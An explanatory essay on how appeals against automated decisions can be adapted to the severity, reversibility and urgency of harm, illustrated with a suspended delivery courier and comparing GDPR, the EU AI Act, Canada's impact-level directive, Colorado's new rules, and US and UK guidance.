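# Adapting appeals against automated decisions to urgency, severity and context

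## What contesting an automated decision involves

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or materially influences. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, employers to screen applicants, public agencies to pay or stop benefits, and online platforms to remove posts and close accounts. Some of these decisions are wrong, and people increasingly have a legal right to challenge them. Contestation means challenging a decision to get it reviewed, corrected or reversed. Procedures differ widely in speed and thoroughness, and one that suits a rejected job applicant may be useless to a patient whose insurer has refused a hospital stay.

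In a hypothetical case, a courier who delivers meals through an app breaks her phone on Thursday afternoon and buys another between two deliveries. That night the platform's fraud model gives her account a score of 0.91, mainly because the account appeared on two devices within an hour. The platform suspends any account that scores above 0.80. At seven the next morning she cannot log in, and a message mentions "irregular account activity". Couriers and drivers have taken similar real cases to court.

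The severity of a wrong decision is how much it harms the person, counting the size of the harm, its duration and its reversibility. Reversibility is how far a later correction can restore what the person lost. If a platform reopens a worker's account on Monday and pays her for the missed shifts, it has undone most of the damage. If she misses her rent and loses her flat, a correction three months later restores very little.

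The platform also has reason to hurry, because a thief who has taken over an account can run false orders through it all night. The urgency to act is the harm that grows while the decision-maker waits before acting. The urgency to review is the harm that grows for a wrongly affected person while an appeal is pending. Both are high in her case, where each day of waiting for review costs her roughly a day's pay.

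The platform chose later review, in which the suspension takes effect first and the platform hears the courier afterwards. Under prior review, it would have asked her about the second device before suspending her. It could also grant a stay, which pauses the decision's effects while a challenge is pending, or run an expedited track, a separate appeal route with a shorter deadline for cases that qualify as urgent. Any of these routes should lead to human review, meaning reconsideration by a person who has the information and authority to change the decision, rather than by a support agent who can only resend the original message.

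The appeal figures that platforms sometimes publish are easy to misread. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 couriers, 50 of them appeal and 20 win. The appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people challenge, is 5%. The overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change, is 40%. Neither is the error rate, the share of all suspensions that were wrong, because nobody reviewed the other 950.

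### Explanation, recourse and oversight

The courier will probably ask first why the platform suspended her, but even a good answer may not enable her to challenge the suspension. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but cannot verify it, test other inputs or produce evidence against it. The organisation gives the explanation and chooses its content, whereas in contestation the affected person directs the inquiry, on the premise that the decision may be wrong. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for US government systems, likewise defines contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively, and treats explanation as one of several requirements for it.

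Recourse is advice on what to change to get a better result next time. It is often given as a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the output would differ if some input were different, such as "the loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher". For the courier, the advice might be to use one device per shift. That could help her next month, but it would not lift today's suspension, and it assumes the platform is right about what happened on Thursday. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which presumes that the decision is valid, from contestation, which presumes that it may be incorrect.

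Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse aims at a future decision, while contestation challenges a past one. They also describe recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial. An organisation may prefer that nobody finds the error, because admitting it can reduce trust in the organisation or expose it to liability. Recourse also requires information about features the person can change, such as savings or work experience, while a complaint of discrimination usually depends on features she cannot easily change, such as race or age.

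Oversight before the decision covers audits, tests, impact assessments and the choice whether to use a model at all. Huang and Grote discuss these as matters of justification, which concerns the model's use across a whole population and places the burden of proof on developers and decision-makers. In contestation, the affected person has to find the error in a single decision. Good oversight reduces the number of wrong decisions but doesn't identify the ones that remain. If a model wrongly suspends one in a thousand honest couriers, a platform with 200,000 honest couriers will wrongly suspend 200 of them, and an excellent audit result won't help them. Challenges can also improve oversight. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the system itself.

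### What the person has to show

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They base their definition of contestability on the triggering standard, which requires a serious possibility of error. The courier's receipt for a new phone, dated Thursday afternoon, would meet it. Before reversing the suspension, the platform might also want to compare the device records with the delivery log.

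Proof takes time to gather, so a platform that demands full proof before it opens a review delays the people who lose most by waiting. It can instead grant something useful, such as temporary reinstatement, to people who meet the lower standard. But thieves can also write plausible statements, and reviewers have to read them.

What could meet the higher standard? Freiesleben and colleagues answer with a small formal model. Let *y* be 1 if the courier is honest and 0 if she is not. The platform cannot observe *y*, so it relies on recorded features *x*, such as devices, locations and cancelled orders, and keeps the account open if the probability of honesty exceeds a threshold *τ*. Three decisions then need separating:

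- the normatively correct decision, which is simply *y*;
- the epistemically correct decision, which is 1 if *p(x)* > *τ*, where *p(x)* is the true probability that a person with features *x* is honest;
- the actual decision, which is 1 if *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*, where *p̂* is the platform's estimated model and *x̃* the data it holds.

If the fraud score is a probability, the courier's estimated chance of being honest is 0.09 and *τ* is 0.20. Her suspension is epistemically contestable if her true features warrant a different decision, and normatively contestable if she is in fact honest.

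Three kinds of evidence can establish such a mismatch. The first is wrong data. Suppose the log wrongly shows both phones active at the same moment, and with the correct times her score would fall below the suspension line. To prove this, she has to see her data and run the model on corrected values. The second is predictive multiplicity, the disagreement among models that are equally well supported. Suppose the platform trains its model 100 times, varying only arbitrary or equally defensible design choices, and 30 versions clear her while 70 suspend her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the 100 versions are wrong about her, so the estimated chance that the platform's own version misjudged her is at least 30%. The third is overruling evidence, which lies outside the model's features, such as a restaurant's confirmation that she collected the order in person.

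She can get the restaurant's confirmation herself within hours, but she depends on the platform for the other two. A 30% chance of error also seems a better reason to review the suspension than to reverse it outright, unless the platform considers a wrongful suspension much worse than a missed fraud.

The usual tools for explaining models help less than their reputation suggests. Freiesleben and colleagues examine counterfactual explanations and two other common methods: LIME, which estimates how each feature pushes the score up or down near the case, and Anchors, which finds a set of feature values that is enough to fix the result. They prove that when such an explanation conflicts with a sound human intuition, the conflict reveals at most an error somewhere among similar cases, so the decision at hand may still be correct. Huang and Grote are more hopeful about one type of counterfactual.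 If changing only a person's race would have reversed a rejection, that person has grounds to demand a review. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, since the first is about what justifies reversing a decision and the second is about what justifies reviewing it.

Even so, Huang and Grote see a practical difficulty in having to check protected features in combination as well as separately. An applicant might still have been refused an interview if only their race were changed to white or only their sex to male, but have got one if both were changed. Two protected features therefore require three checks, and five require 31. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model themselves a limited number of times, and both Freiesleben and colleagues and Stewart make similar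 proposals. Fraud models also need the limit because thieves could use unlimited queries to learn how to stay below the threshold. In high-risk domains, Stewart would route access through licensed representatives.

### The parts of a procedure

Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can break down. The person may not know why the decision went against her. She may have an explanation but no evidence to test it with. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it. An appeal body may exist but have no published criteria for a successful appeal. Or she may win and still see nothing corrected, as when a credit bureau admits an error but does not change the record.

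Stewart coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, claimants with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for claimants without access. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because Section 230, a US statute that shields platforms from many lawsuits, blocked the claims.

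The contrast is striking but is weak evidence of cause because, as Stewart acknowledges, lawyers tend to bring the cases they can prove. The coding rules probably also widen the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such claimants were more likely to win anyway. A single researcher did all the coding. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still running, compared with 31 of the 140 with access. Stewart suggests that disputes over evidence may themselves cause delay.

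Nine parts of a procedure can vary, and a designer can set each of them differently for different kinds of decision.

| Part | What can vary | A possible setting for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | When the person learns of the decision and of the software's role | A message on suspension that mentions the fraud model |
| Reasons | Anything from a stock phrase to specific facts | "Two devices within one hour" |
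| Who may challenge | The person alone, or also a representative or group | A union files for all couriers suspended that night |
| Timing | Prior review or later review | A text message asking about the new phone before any suspension |
| Effects meanwhile | Full effect, partial effect or a stay | She keeps delivering, but the platform holds back her payouts |
| Reviewer | The same team, other staff or an outside body | An employee who had no part in the suspension |
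| Evidence | What the person may see, submit and test | Her device log and a rerun of the score on corrected data |
| Deadline | Time to file and time to answer | 30 days to appeal, 24 hours for a reply |
| Remedy | Correction, reinstatement, compensation | A reopened account, lost pay and a deleted fraud flag |

The settings interact. Review after the decision, with an automatic stay, leaves the courier nearly as well off as review before it would. A 24-hour deadline does little good if the reviewer cannot see the device log. Notice comes before everything else. Landau and colleagues want agencies to notify the public before adopting a system, so that people can object to the system as a whole, and to notify each individual whose case the system helps decide. They also want agencies to be able to reproduce a contested decision, which requires records of the model version and the inputs.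 A platform that retrains its fraud model every week and keeps no old versions cannot reproduce a score once the model has been retrained.

### Rules, standards and the origins of a right to contest

The legal debate usually starts from *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron. Due process is the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the state takes something important from a person. Citron argued that automation in public agencies was eroding this guarantee. People lost benefits without usable notice or a meaningful hearing, and programmers changed policy when they translated it into code, without the public consultation that new rules require. In Colorado, programmers had written hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron's remedies included audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each decision,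 and training for hearing officers on the human tendency to trust computers too much.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) extends Citron's argument about government to private companies. US proposals at the time relied mainly on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments, and Kaminski and Urban want to add an individual right. They sort contestation systems along two axes. One runs from rules, which fix the steps in advance, to standards, which state an aim and leave the steps open. The other runs from systems that mainly provide a procedure to systems that also give the person a substantive right, meaning a claim to a particular result. They illustrate each of the four resulting archetypes with an existing law.

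A procedural standard is the lightest way to regulate how people contest decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants a right to contest certain automated decisions and leaves most of the process to the organisation that made them. A procedural rule specifies the process in more detail. Under the notice-and-takedown system of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host removes material after a copyright complaint. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the host restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

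The US Fair Credit Billing Act combines detailed rules with substantive rights. It defines billing errors, gives the card issuer at most 90 days to resolve a dispute, and lets the cardholder withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The European "right to be forgotten" is a substantive right in the form of a standard. A person can have certain search results about her removed, but the search engine has to weigh her privacy against the public's interest in each case.

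The choice between rules and standards affects how long the courier waits for an answer. Under a fixed rule, she would know the date by which the platform must answer, and the deadline would be the same whatever her circumstances. A standard such as "without undue delay" could get her an answer the same day, but it could also let the platform argue that three weeks was reasonable.

### EU law in December 2026

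Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The word "solely" narrows the protection, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

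Article 22 of the GDPR sets no deadline for responding when someone contests an automated decision. The general rule in Article 12(3) gives organisations one month to tell a person what they have done about her request, and they may extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. The same time limit applies whether the decision suspends a person's livelihood or refuses her a store card. Article 22(3) also does not provide for pausing the decision while it is contested or for handling urgent cases faster.

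On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed two "digital omnibus" regulations, one of which would amend the GDPR, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. The amendment is under negotiation. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights objects to its treatment of Article 22. She argues that it would loosen the test of contractual necessity, so that a company could justify automation by the way it had designed its own service. Her objection concerns when companies may automate, but a looser test would also make the right to contest automated decisions more important.

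The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would also let organisations treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can show abusive intent. This could affect people who use such requests to collect evidence for an appeal. The GDPR amendments are still a proposal, and Article 22(3) applies unchanged.

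Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The right applies when a decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). Annex III includes workforce management, so the courier's fraud score could plausibly fall under it.

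The second omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules on Annex III systems, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has applied since the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation is therefore in force, but the classification it depends on is not, and it is unclear whether a deployer must answer a request made today. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A platform that does not significantly change its fraud model's design may therefore never have to give the courier an explanation under Article 86.

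*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 provides no appeal, reviewer or power to reverse the decision, so the courier would have to take the explanation to another procedure. It also sets no time limit for the explanation, so she could lose weeks of work before she knew what to contest.

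## How severity is measured and what it changes

Under the GDPR, a company generally has one month to respond when someone challenges an automated decision, whether that person is a courier who lost her livelihood or a shopper who was refused a store card. Some newer rules vary the procedure according to how severe the harm is, so someone has to measure the harm first.

Severity depends on a harm's size, duration and reversibility. Size and duration multiply each other, while reversibility can change as the person waits. If the courier loses $100 a day, a five-day suspension costs her $500, which the platform can repay. But if the missing money also forces her to move while she waits, and the platform doesn't cover the $3,000 cost of moving, most of the harm is permanent.

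Vulnerability describes the person affected by the decision. A five-day suspension does less harm to someone with savings or a helpful family, but it can lead to eviction for someone who is ill or in debt. Because vulnerability affects severity through the other three components, a score that also counts it separately may count it twice.

The number of people affected is a poor guide to how quickly any one of them needs an answer. A model that delays a thousand payouts by an hour may do more total damage than one that wrongly closes a single courier's account, but that courier has the stronger claim to a fast review. The number of people affected matters more when an organisation decides whether to switch the model off or reopen every similar case without waiting for appeals.

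### Canada's questionnaire and four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* grades whole systems before they go into use. It covers most federal institutions that use software to make administrative decisions, or related assessments, about clients. The requirements below come from the version that took effect in April 2023, which the Secretariat revised in 2025.

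The official in charge of a programme first completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the project, the software, its data and the decisions it will affect. Some questions cover how strongly a decision affects people's rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects last, whether anyone can undo them and whether the clients are particularly vulnerable. The answers earn points, and the raw score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. A second group of questions covers mitigation, such as consultation and testing. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may take 15% off its raw score. The final score determines the impact level, with Level I running up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%. The department publishes the result before the system goes live and updates it when the system's functions or scope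 change.

The directive describes Level I decisions as having little or no impact, with effects that are often reversible and brief. Level II decisions have moderate impacts that are likely reversible and short-term. Level III decisions have high impacts that can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing. Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible and perpetual.

A simplified version with six questions, each worth up to four points, shows how the scoring works. The real questionnaire is much longer, and the points below are invented.

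| Question | Refund of a $12 park fee | Disability pension | Emergency visa for a funeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on rights | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Effect on health | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Effect on economic interests | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversal | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Duration | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Vulnerability of clients | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 5 (21%) | 21 (88%) | 11 (46%) |
| Level | I | IV | II |

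The park fee and the pension receive the levels most people would give them. The visa case is rated Level II, which the directive associates with reversible, short-term effects, even though a missed funeral is irreversible. This can happen because points are added together, so low scores on money and health offset a permanent loss. A designer could prevent this by adding a rule that any irreversible effect raises a system to at least Level III.

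Another problem is that the mitigation discount can lower a system's level without reducing what a wrongly refused person loses. With full credit for mitigation, the pension system drops from 87.5% to about 74%, which is Level III. A system with a raw score of 56% would drop to about 48% and move from Level III to Level II, where software may decide without direct human involvement. Good testing reduces the number of people wrongly refused, so the discount makes sense for approving a system, but much less sense for deciding what an affected person should get. Publishing the answers is an important check, because the department scores its own system and has less work to do at a lower level.

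The level then determines the safeguards. The two ends of the scale compare as follows.

| Safeguard | Level I | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel, and published documentation |
| Reasons | A published general explanation of common results | An individual explanation with every denial |
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | A person makes the final decision |
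| Outside experts who examine the system | None | At least two |
| Staff training | None | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | Treasury Board |
| Recourse | Any options that already apply | The same |

Testing for bias, monitoring of outcomes, checks on data quality and legal consultation apply at every level. So does the recourse clause, which requires departments to provide clients with "any applicable recourse options" for challenging the decision. The clause doesn't create a new appeal, and it sets no deadline for an answer or rule on what happens to the decision in the meantime. A person refused a disability pension gets better reasons and a human decision-maker, but the speed of her appeal depends on other law. The person who made the final decision is also no substitute for a separate reviewer, because they would be reconsidering their own work.

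According to the directive's definition of procedural fairness, the law requires more fairness as a decision's significance and its impact on rights increase. A department could therefore meet every requirement for the decision's level and still owe a particular client more fairness.

### Colorado's test of commercial reasonableness

Colorado considers severity later, when someone requests a review. The governor signed an act on automated decisions on 14 May 2026, and companies' main duties under it begin on 1 January 2027. The act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). After an adverse outcome, a person may correct the data behind it and request human review. People can't sue under the act itself, which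 the state's attorney general enforces.

The right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the attorney general's department had to work out what that means. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* lists seven factors:

- the type of review required;
- the magnitude of the harm;
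- the reversibility of the outcome;
- the value of examining the available evidence;
- the company's size and capacity;
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

No single factor decides whether a decision should be reviewed. Two factors concern the harm and three concern the company's resources. A tenant with a small landlord could therefore have a weaker claim to review than a tenant with a large landlord, even though both lose their homes.

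The draft limits this effect by presuming that review is commercially reasonable if the harm is "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The company can rebut the presumption by showing that review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. Whether or not the presumption applies, a company that refuses a review has to justify the refusal with specific evidence.

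Three examples in the draft show this in practice. In the first, a property manager's software predicts that a low-income tenant won't pay her rent, and the company decides not to renew her lease. She finds that the data include rental violations that an investigation had cleared her of. The software can't take the investigation into account, so rerunning it would be pointless and the reviewer has to read her evidence. In a variation, her data are correct and her record is spotless, which suggests that the software malfunctioned. The reviewer should then audit the software and, if nobody can repair it, consider her evidence from scratch. In the last example, a store refuses a shopper a credit card at the checkout. The reviewer can stop after confirming that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the cut-off.

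The rule requires severe and irreversible harm as well as denial of a basic need, but the lease example applies the presumption simply because the tenant loses housing. A landlord can usually still renew a lease until someone else has signed for the flat. If companies read the rule literally, they could argue that most lost leases are reversible when the tenant complains. The second ground for rebuttal is hard to apply because a company often can't know that a review would change nothing until it has done most of the review.

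Severity also affects who may review a decision, because the reviewer's understanding of the subject has to be "commensurate with the nature of, and negative consequences resulting from" the outcome. Someone who checks store-card refusals needs to know how the cut-off works, while someone who reviews a lost lease should be able to judge rental records and investigations.

Severity doesn't affect the deadlines, which are the same for a lease and a store card. The company has 30 days to explain an adverse outcome and 45 to answer a request for data. It must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. If it uses all the time available, a tenant who waits for her data before requesting a review gets her answer 120 days after the decision. She may request the review without the data, but in the lease example the data revealed the error. The draft's provision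 for a stay "where possible" would matter a great deal to her.

### From the August draft to the adopted rules

The department revised the draft on 6 October, after more than sixty comments. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the revision kept the presumption and the 10-day and 45-day deadlines. It added food, shelter and required medical care as examples of basic needs, and it allowed companies to use outside reviewers if the contract prevents the company from influencing individual decisions. It also dropped the separate duty to disclose the principal reasons for an outcome, although the phrase remained in several examples. This hurts the tenant, who needs to know which violations counted against her before she can answer them.

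The department adopted final rules on 19 November. National Law Review's summary, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), confirms that companies weigh consumer harm, cost, feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, and that they need specific evidence to refuse a review, but it doesn't mention the presumption or the review deadlines. The rules will be published after the attorney general issues a formal opinion, and will become final 20 days later. Enforcement may take longer because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from adoption to ask the court to block the act. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on that motion.

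The reference to medical care may also have less effect than it seems. According to Mondaq, organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are generally exempt, and the department reads the act as not applying to state and local governments. The act also excludes fraud prevention, so the courier's suspension would probably fall outside it.

### What industry objects to

The objections concern cost, time and the number of decisions the act covers. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the department published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had answered that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious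 and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw correctly replies that this statement doesn't bind anyone, and proposes writing it into the rules along with a chance to correct violations. The act already requires the attorney general, until 2030, to give a company 60 days to cure a violation, if a cure is possible, before taking action.

The department's critics had a way to seek a cost estimate. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, anyone may request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a proposed rule's publication. But five days is short, and the lack of an estimate is a real gap in a scheme in which companies must judge what is commercially reasonable. Without knowing what a typical review costs, neither a landlord nor a tenant can easily tell when a refusal is justified.

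Crenshaw also argues that the rules on review go beyond the act, which the Chamber reads as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The August draft, however, cites the act for a further duty to consider relevant, available evidence. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) says it aims to clarify when a review is "meaningful". The department's position is more convincing, at least for grave decisions, because a trained employee with full authority who sees only the tenant's score has no basis for overriding it.

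CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wants the rules to cover fewer decisions. Colorado's act applies when software is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, whereas California's rules apply when it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. CCIA warns that Colorado's lower threshold could disrupt routine business. The reasonableness test partly addresses this concern because it already reduces the burden for minor decisions, as the store-card example shows, but companies would still have to send notices and keep records for all of them.

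Speakers at the public hearing on 26 October also disagreed about how to recognise a meaningful review. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), one question was whether to judge this by the reviewer's independence and the quality of the work or by whether the outcome changed. The August draft treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, but this is weak evidence because a careful reviewer of mostly correct decisions will rarely reverse one. Consumer advocates at the hearing cautioned against changes that would make it harder for people to understand decisions or correct their data. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

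### One category in Washington, one time limit in London

The US federal government uses a single category, "high-impact" AI, instead of several levels. The White House Office of Management and Budget set it out in Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. A federal agency's system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency has to follow a common set of practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

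A single threshold is easy to apply and leaves little room to argue that a system belongs at a lower level. It also makes the threshold more important, since a system just below it has none of these duties and a system far above it has no more duties than one that barely qualifies. The memorandum doesn't define "timely" as a number of days. An agency could answer an appeal about a stopped disability payment faster than one about a delayed licence, but the category doesn't require it to. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular use, for instance if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights.

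The UK data protection regulator's draft guidance of March 2026 on automated decisions lists, among the contextual factors that organisations should consider, whether they can reverse a decision within a given time. This is more precise than asking whether a decision is reversible at all. If a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage and corrects the error in two days, the buyer probably still gets the house, but after three weeks the seller may have accepted another offer.

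The guidance nevertheless keeps one outer time limit for all decisions. An organisation that takes the factor seriously will answer the house buyer sooner, but others can still use the full period. Canada, Colorado and the UK all consider how reversible the harm is, but none sets a shorter binding deadline for the appeal on that basis.

### The same $400

Suppose a benefits agency's software finds apparent overpayments of $400 and deducts them from people's next payments. It makes 10,000 deductions a year, of which 200 are wrong. Of the 200 people affected, 190 each lose about $20 to phone calls and perhaps a bank charge before the agency returns the money. The other ten have no savings and have rent due that week, so they lose their tenancies, at a cost of $8,000 each.

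The total harm is 190 × $20 + 10 × $8,000 = $83,800, or an average of $419 per wrong decision. Nobody in the example suffers a harm close to that average, and ten people bear 95% of the total. An assessor who looked at the average would probably call the impact moderate, which could mean Level II on Canada's scale. Those ten people would then get safeguards designed for the average case.

Grading by type of decision doesn't solve this. "Recovery of overpayments" is a single type, and so is "deductions under $500", which sounds minor. If the agency raised the whole category to a higher level, it would spend most of its effort on people who lose $20. Having a person check every deduction beforehand, at half an hour each, would take 5,000 hours a year.

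Individual grading can find the ten. The agency could ask everyone, before the deduction or in the notice about it, whether losing $400 now would leave them unable to pay for housing, food or medicine within two weeks. If 800 people answered yes, reviewing each case for half an hour would take 400 hours. Some of the 800 would exaggerate, so the agency would have to decide whether to ask for proof. A bank statement is easy to provide, but requiring several documents would shut out some of the people the question is meant to find. Some would also never open the letter, especially if they were ill or had trouble reading.

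Colorado's factors are individual in this way, because they concern the outcome's effect on the person asking for review. They would distinguish a tenant about to lose her flat from one with savings. But the company that would pay for the review also makes the first judgement about whether the harm is serious enough. Each judgement takes time and can itself be wrong, and two employees may give different answers to people in the same position. Requiring specific evidence helps only if somebody outside the company reads it.

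System grading happens in advance, so a department that knows its pension software is at Level IV can train staff and arrange for human decisions before the first claim arrives. Claimants then benefit without having to ask or describe their finances. The grade is also public, so outsiders can criticise it. Grading by type has many of the same advantages and is simpler to explain, but it needs categories that match the harm reasonably well, and loss of housing does this better than any sum of money.

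The methods can be combined if the system or type of decision sets a minimum level and the facts of a case can only raise it. The benefits agency would treat deductions as Level II by default and move anyone who reports an imminent loss of housing, food or medicine to the safeguards of Level III or IV, with a person making the decision. Officials could not move people below the default because they seemed able to afford the loss. The agency could also check records it already holds for warning signs, such as a recent emergency payment, so that getting the higher level doesn't depend entirely on replying to a letter. That would use more personal data and add another automated assessment that may be wrong.

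## What makes a decision urgent, and for whom

A decision's urgency depends on how much the harm it causes will grow over the next hour or day, so a severe harm doesn't always call for a fast answer. If a pension office's software undercounts a 40-year-old woman's working years, she could lose a great deal of money, but nobody has to correct the error this week.

Harm can grow steadily or in jumps. The suspended courier loses about $100 for each day she waits. A tenant whose bank has blocked her rent payment may lose nothing for four days and then owe a late fee on the fifth. For a traveller whose visa application fails just before a funeral, the whole loss comes when she misses the funeral, and after that her appeal is no longer urgent, however strong it is. An office that handles appeals in order of arrival will therefore miss some of these deadlines, because a person who appealed this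 morning may need an answer before one who appealed last week.

The urgency to act and the urgency to review can each be high or low.

| | High urgency to review | Low urgency to review |
|---|---|---|
| **High urgency to act** | A bank blocks a suspected fraudulent transfer of rent money | A spam filter diverts a message |
| **Low urgency to act** | An agency refuses a benefit | A university ranks an applicant, until the enrolment deadline nears |

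Suppose a bank's software flags a $1,200 transfer from a customer's account on the evening before her rent is due. If a thief ordered the transfer, the money could be gone within minutes, but if she ordered it to pay her rent, blocking it makes the rent late. She would bear the harm in either case, and the bank doesn't yet know who ordered the transfer.

A spam filter has to act before anyone opens a dangerous link, but a newsletter wrongly marked as spam can wait until the recipient looks for it. If the same filter misplaces a job offer that expires tomorrow, the case belongs in the top left cell.

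The agency loses little by taking another week to check the benefit application before refusing it. But the applicant may have no income, so she needs a quick review after a refusal. The university can also take its time. If it ranks applicants in January and enrolment closes in May, a challenge in February leaves three months for a careful answer. The same challenge is urgent by the last week of April, even though the ranking and the error in it are the same.

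Acting on a decision also changes how urgent it is for each side. Once the bank has blocked a transfer, the thief can't take the money and the bank has no further reason to hurry, but a customer who needs that money for rent is closer to paying late with each day that passes. This is a good argument for having someone outside the organisation set the review deadline.

### Volume and convenience

Organisations sometimes call a decision urgent because they have many to make. Suppose a benefits agency receives 6,000 applications a month and its staff can decide 4,000. After three months it has 6,000 undecided cases, or six weeks of work. The backlog hurts applicants who have no income and is a good reason to use software, but only the approvals need to be fast. The agency could let software approve the clear cases at once and send the likely refusals to a person.

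People can want a fast decision that isn't urgent. A lender that promises an answer within 30 seconds may win customers from slower rivals, and many applicants like the speed too. But if the lender takes a day over a refusal, the applicant is hardly worse off, and the lender loses little because it wasn't going to lend to her anyway. An organisation can tell urgency from convenience by asking who will be worse off tomorrow if it waits, and by how much. In the case of the stolen courier account, restaurants might cook another $300 of food for false orders. A lender that wants to save on staff would lose nothing comparable by waiting, because it saves the same amount whether it decides today or next week.

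Some urgent decisions are also trivial. If a ticket seller's software wrongly locks out a buyer an hour before a concert, she needs a fast answer, but it can be simple because at worst she misses the concert and loses the price of a ticket. The woman with the wrong pension record can wait longer for the thorough review she needs.

### Four tests for an emergency

An organisation that claims an emergency is usually asking to skip or postpone some protection. The claim should pass four tests:

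- Serious harm is imminent, meaning that it would occur before the normal procedure could finish.
- No slower measure would prevent it.
- The action goes no further than the danger requires.
- The action has an end date, after which it lapses unless someone justifies it again.

The first test depends on both the danger and the length of the normal procedure. A transfer due to leave in an hour is not an emergency if the bank can reach the customer by phone in ten minutes, but it looks like one if the bank has no staff at night. An organisation can therefore create emergencies by understaffing its reviews, and it shouldn't gain extra powers by doing so. It should also have to prove that it passes the tests, since it holds most of the facts.

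Courts ask similar questions when they decide whether an agency may act before a hearing. EU law on live facial recognition has closely related tests. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, police may start using it without approval only if getting approval first was "effectively and objectively" impossible, and they must keep the use to the absolute minimum.

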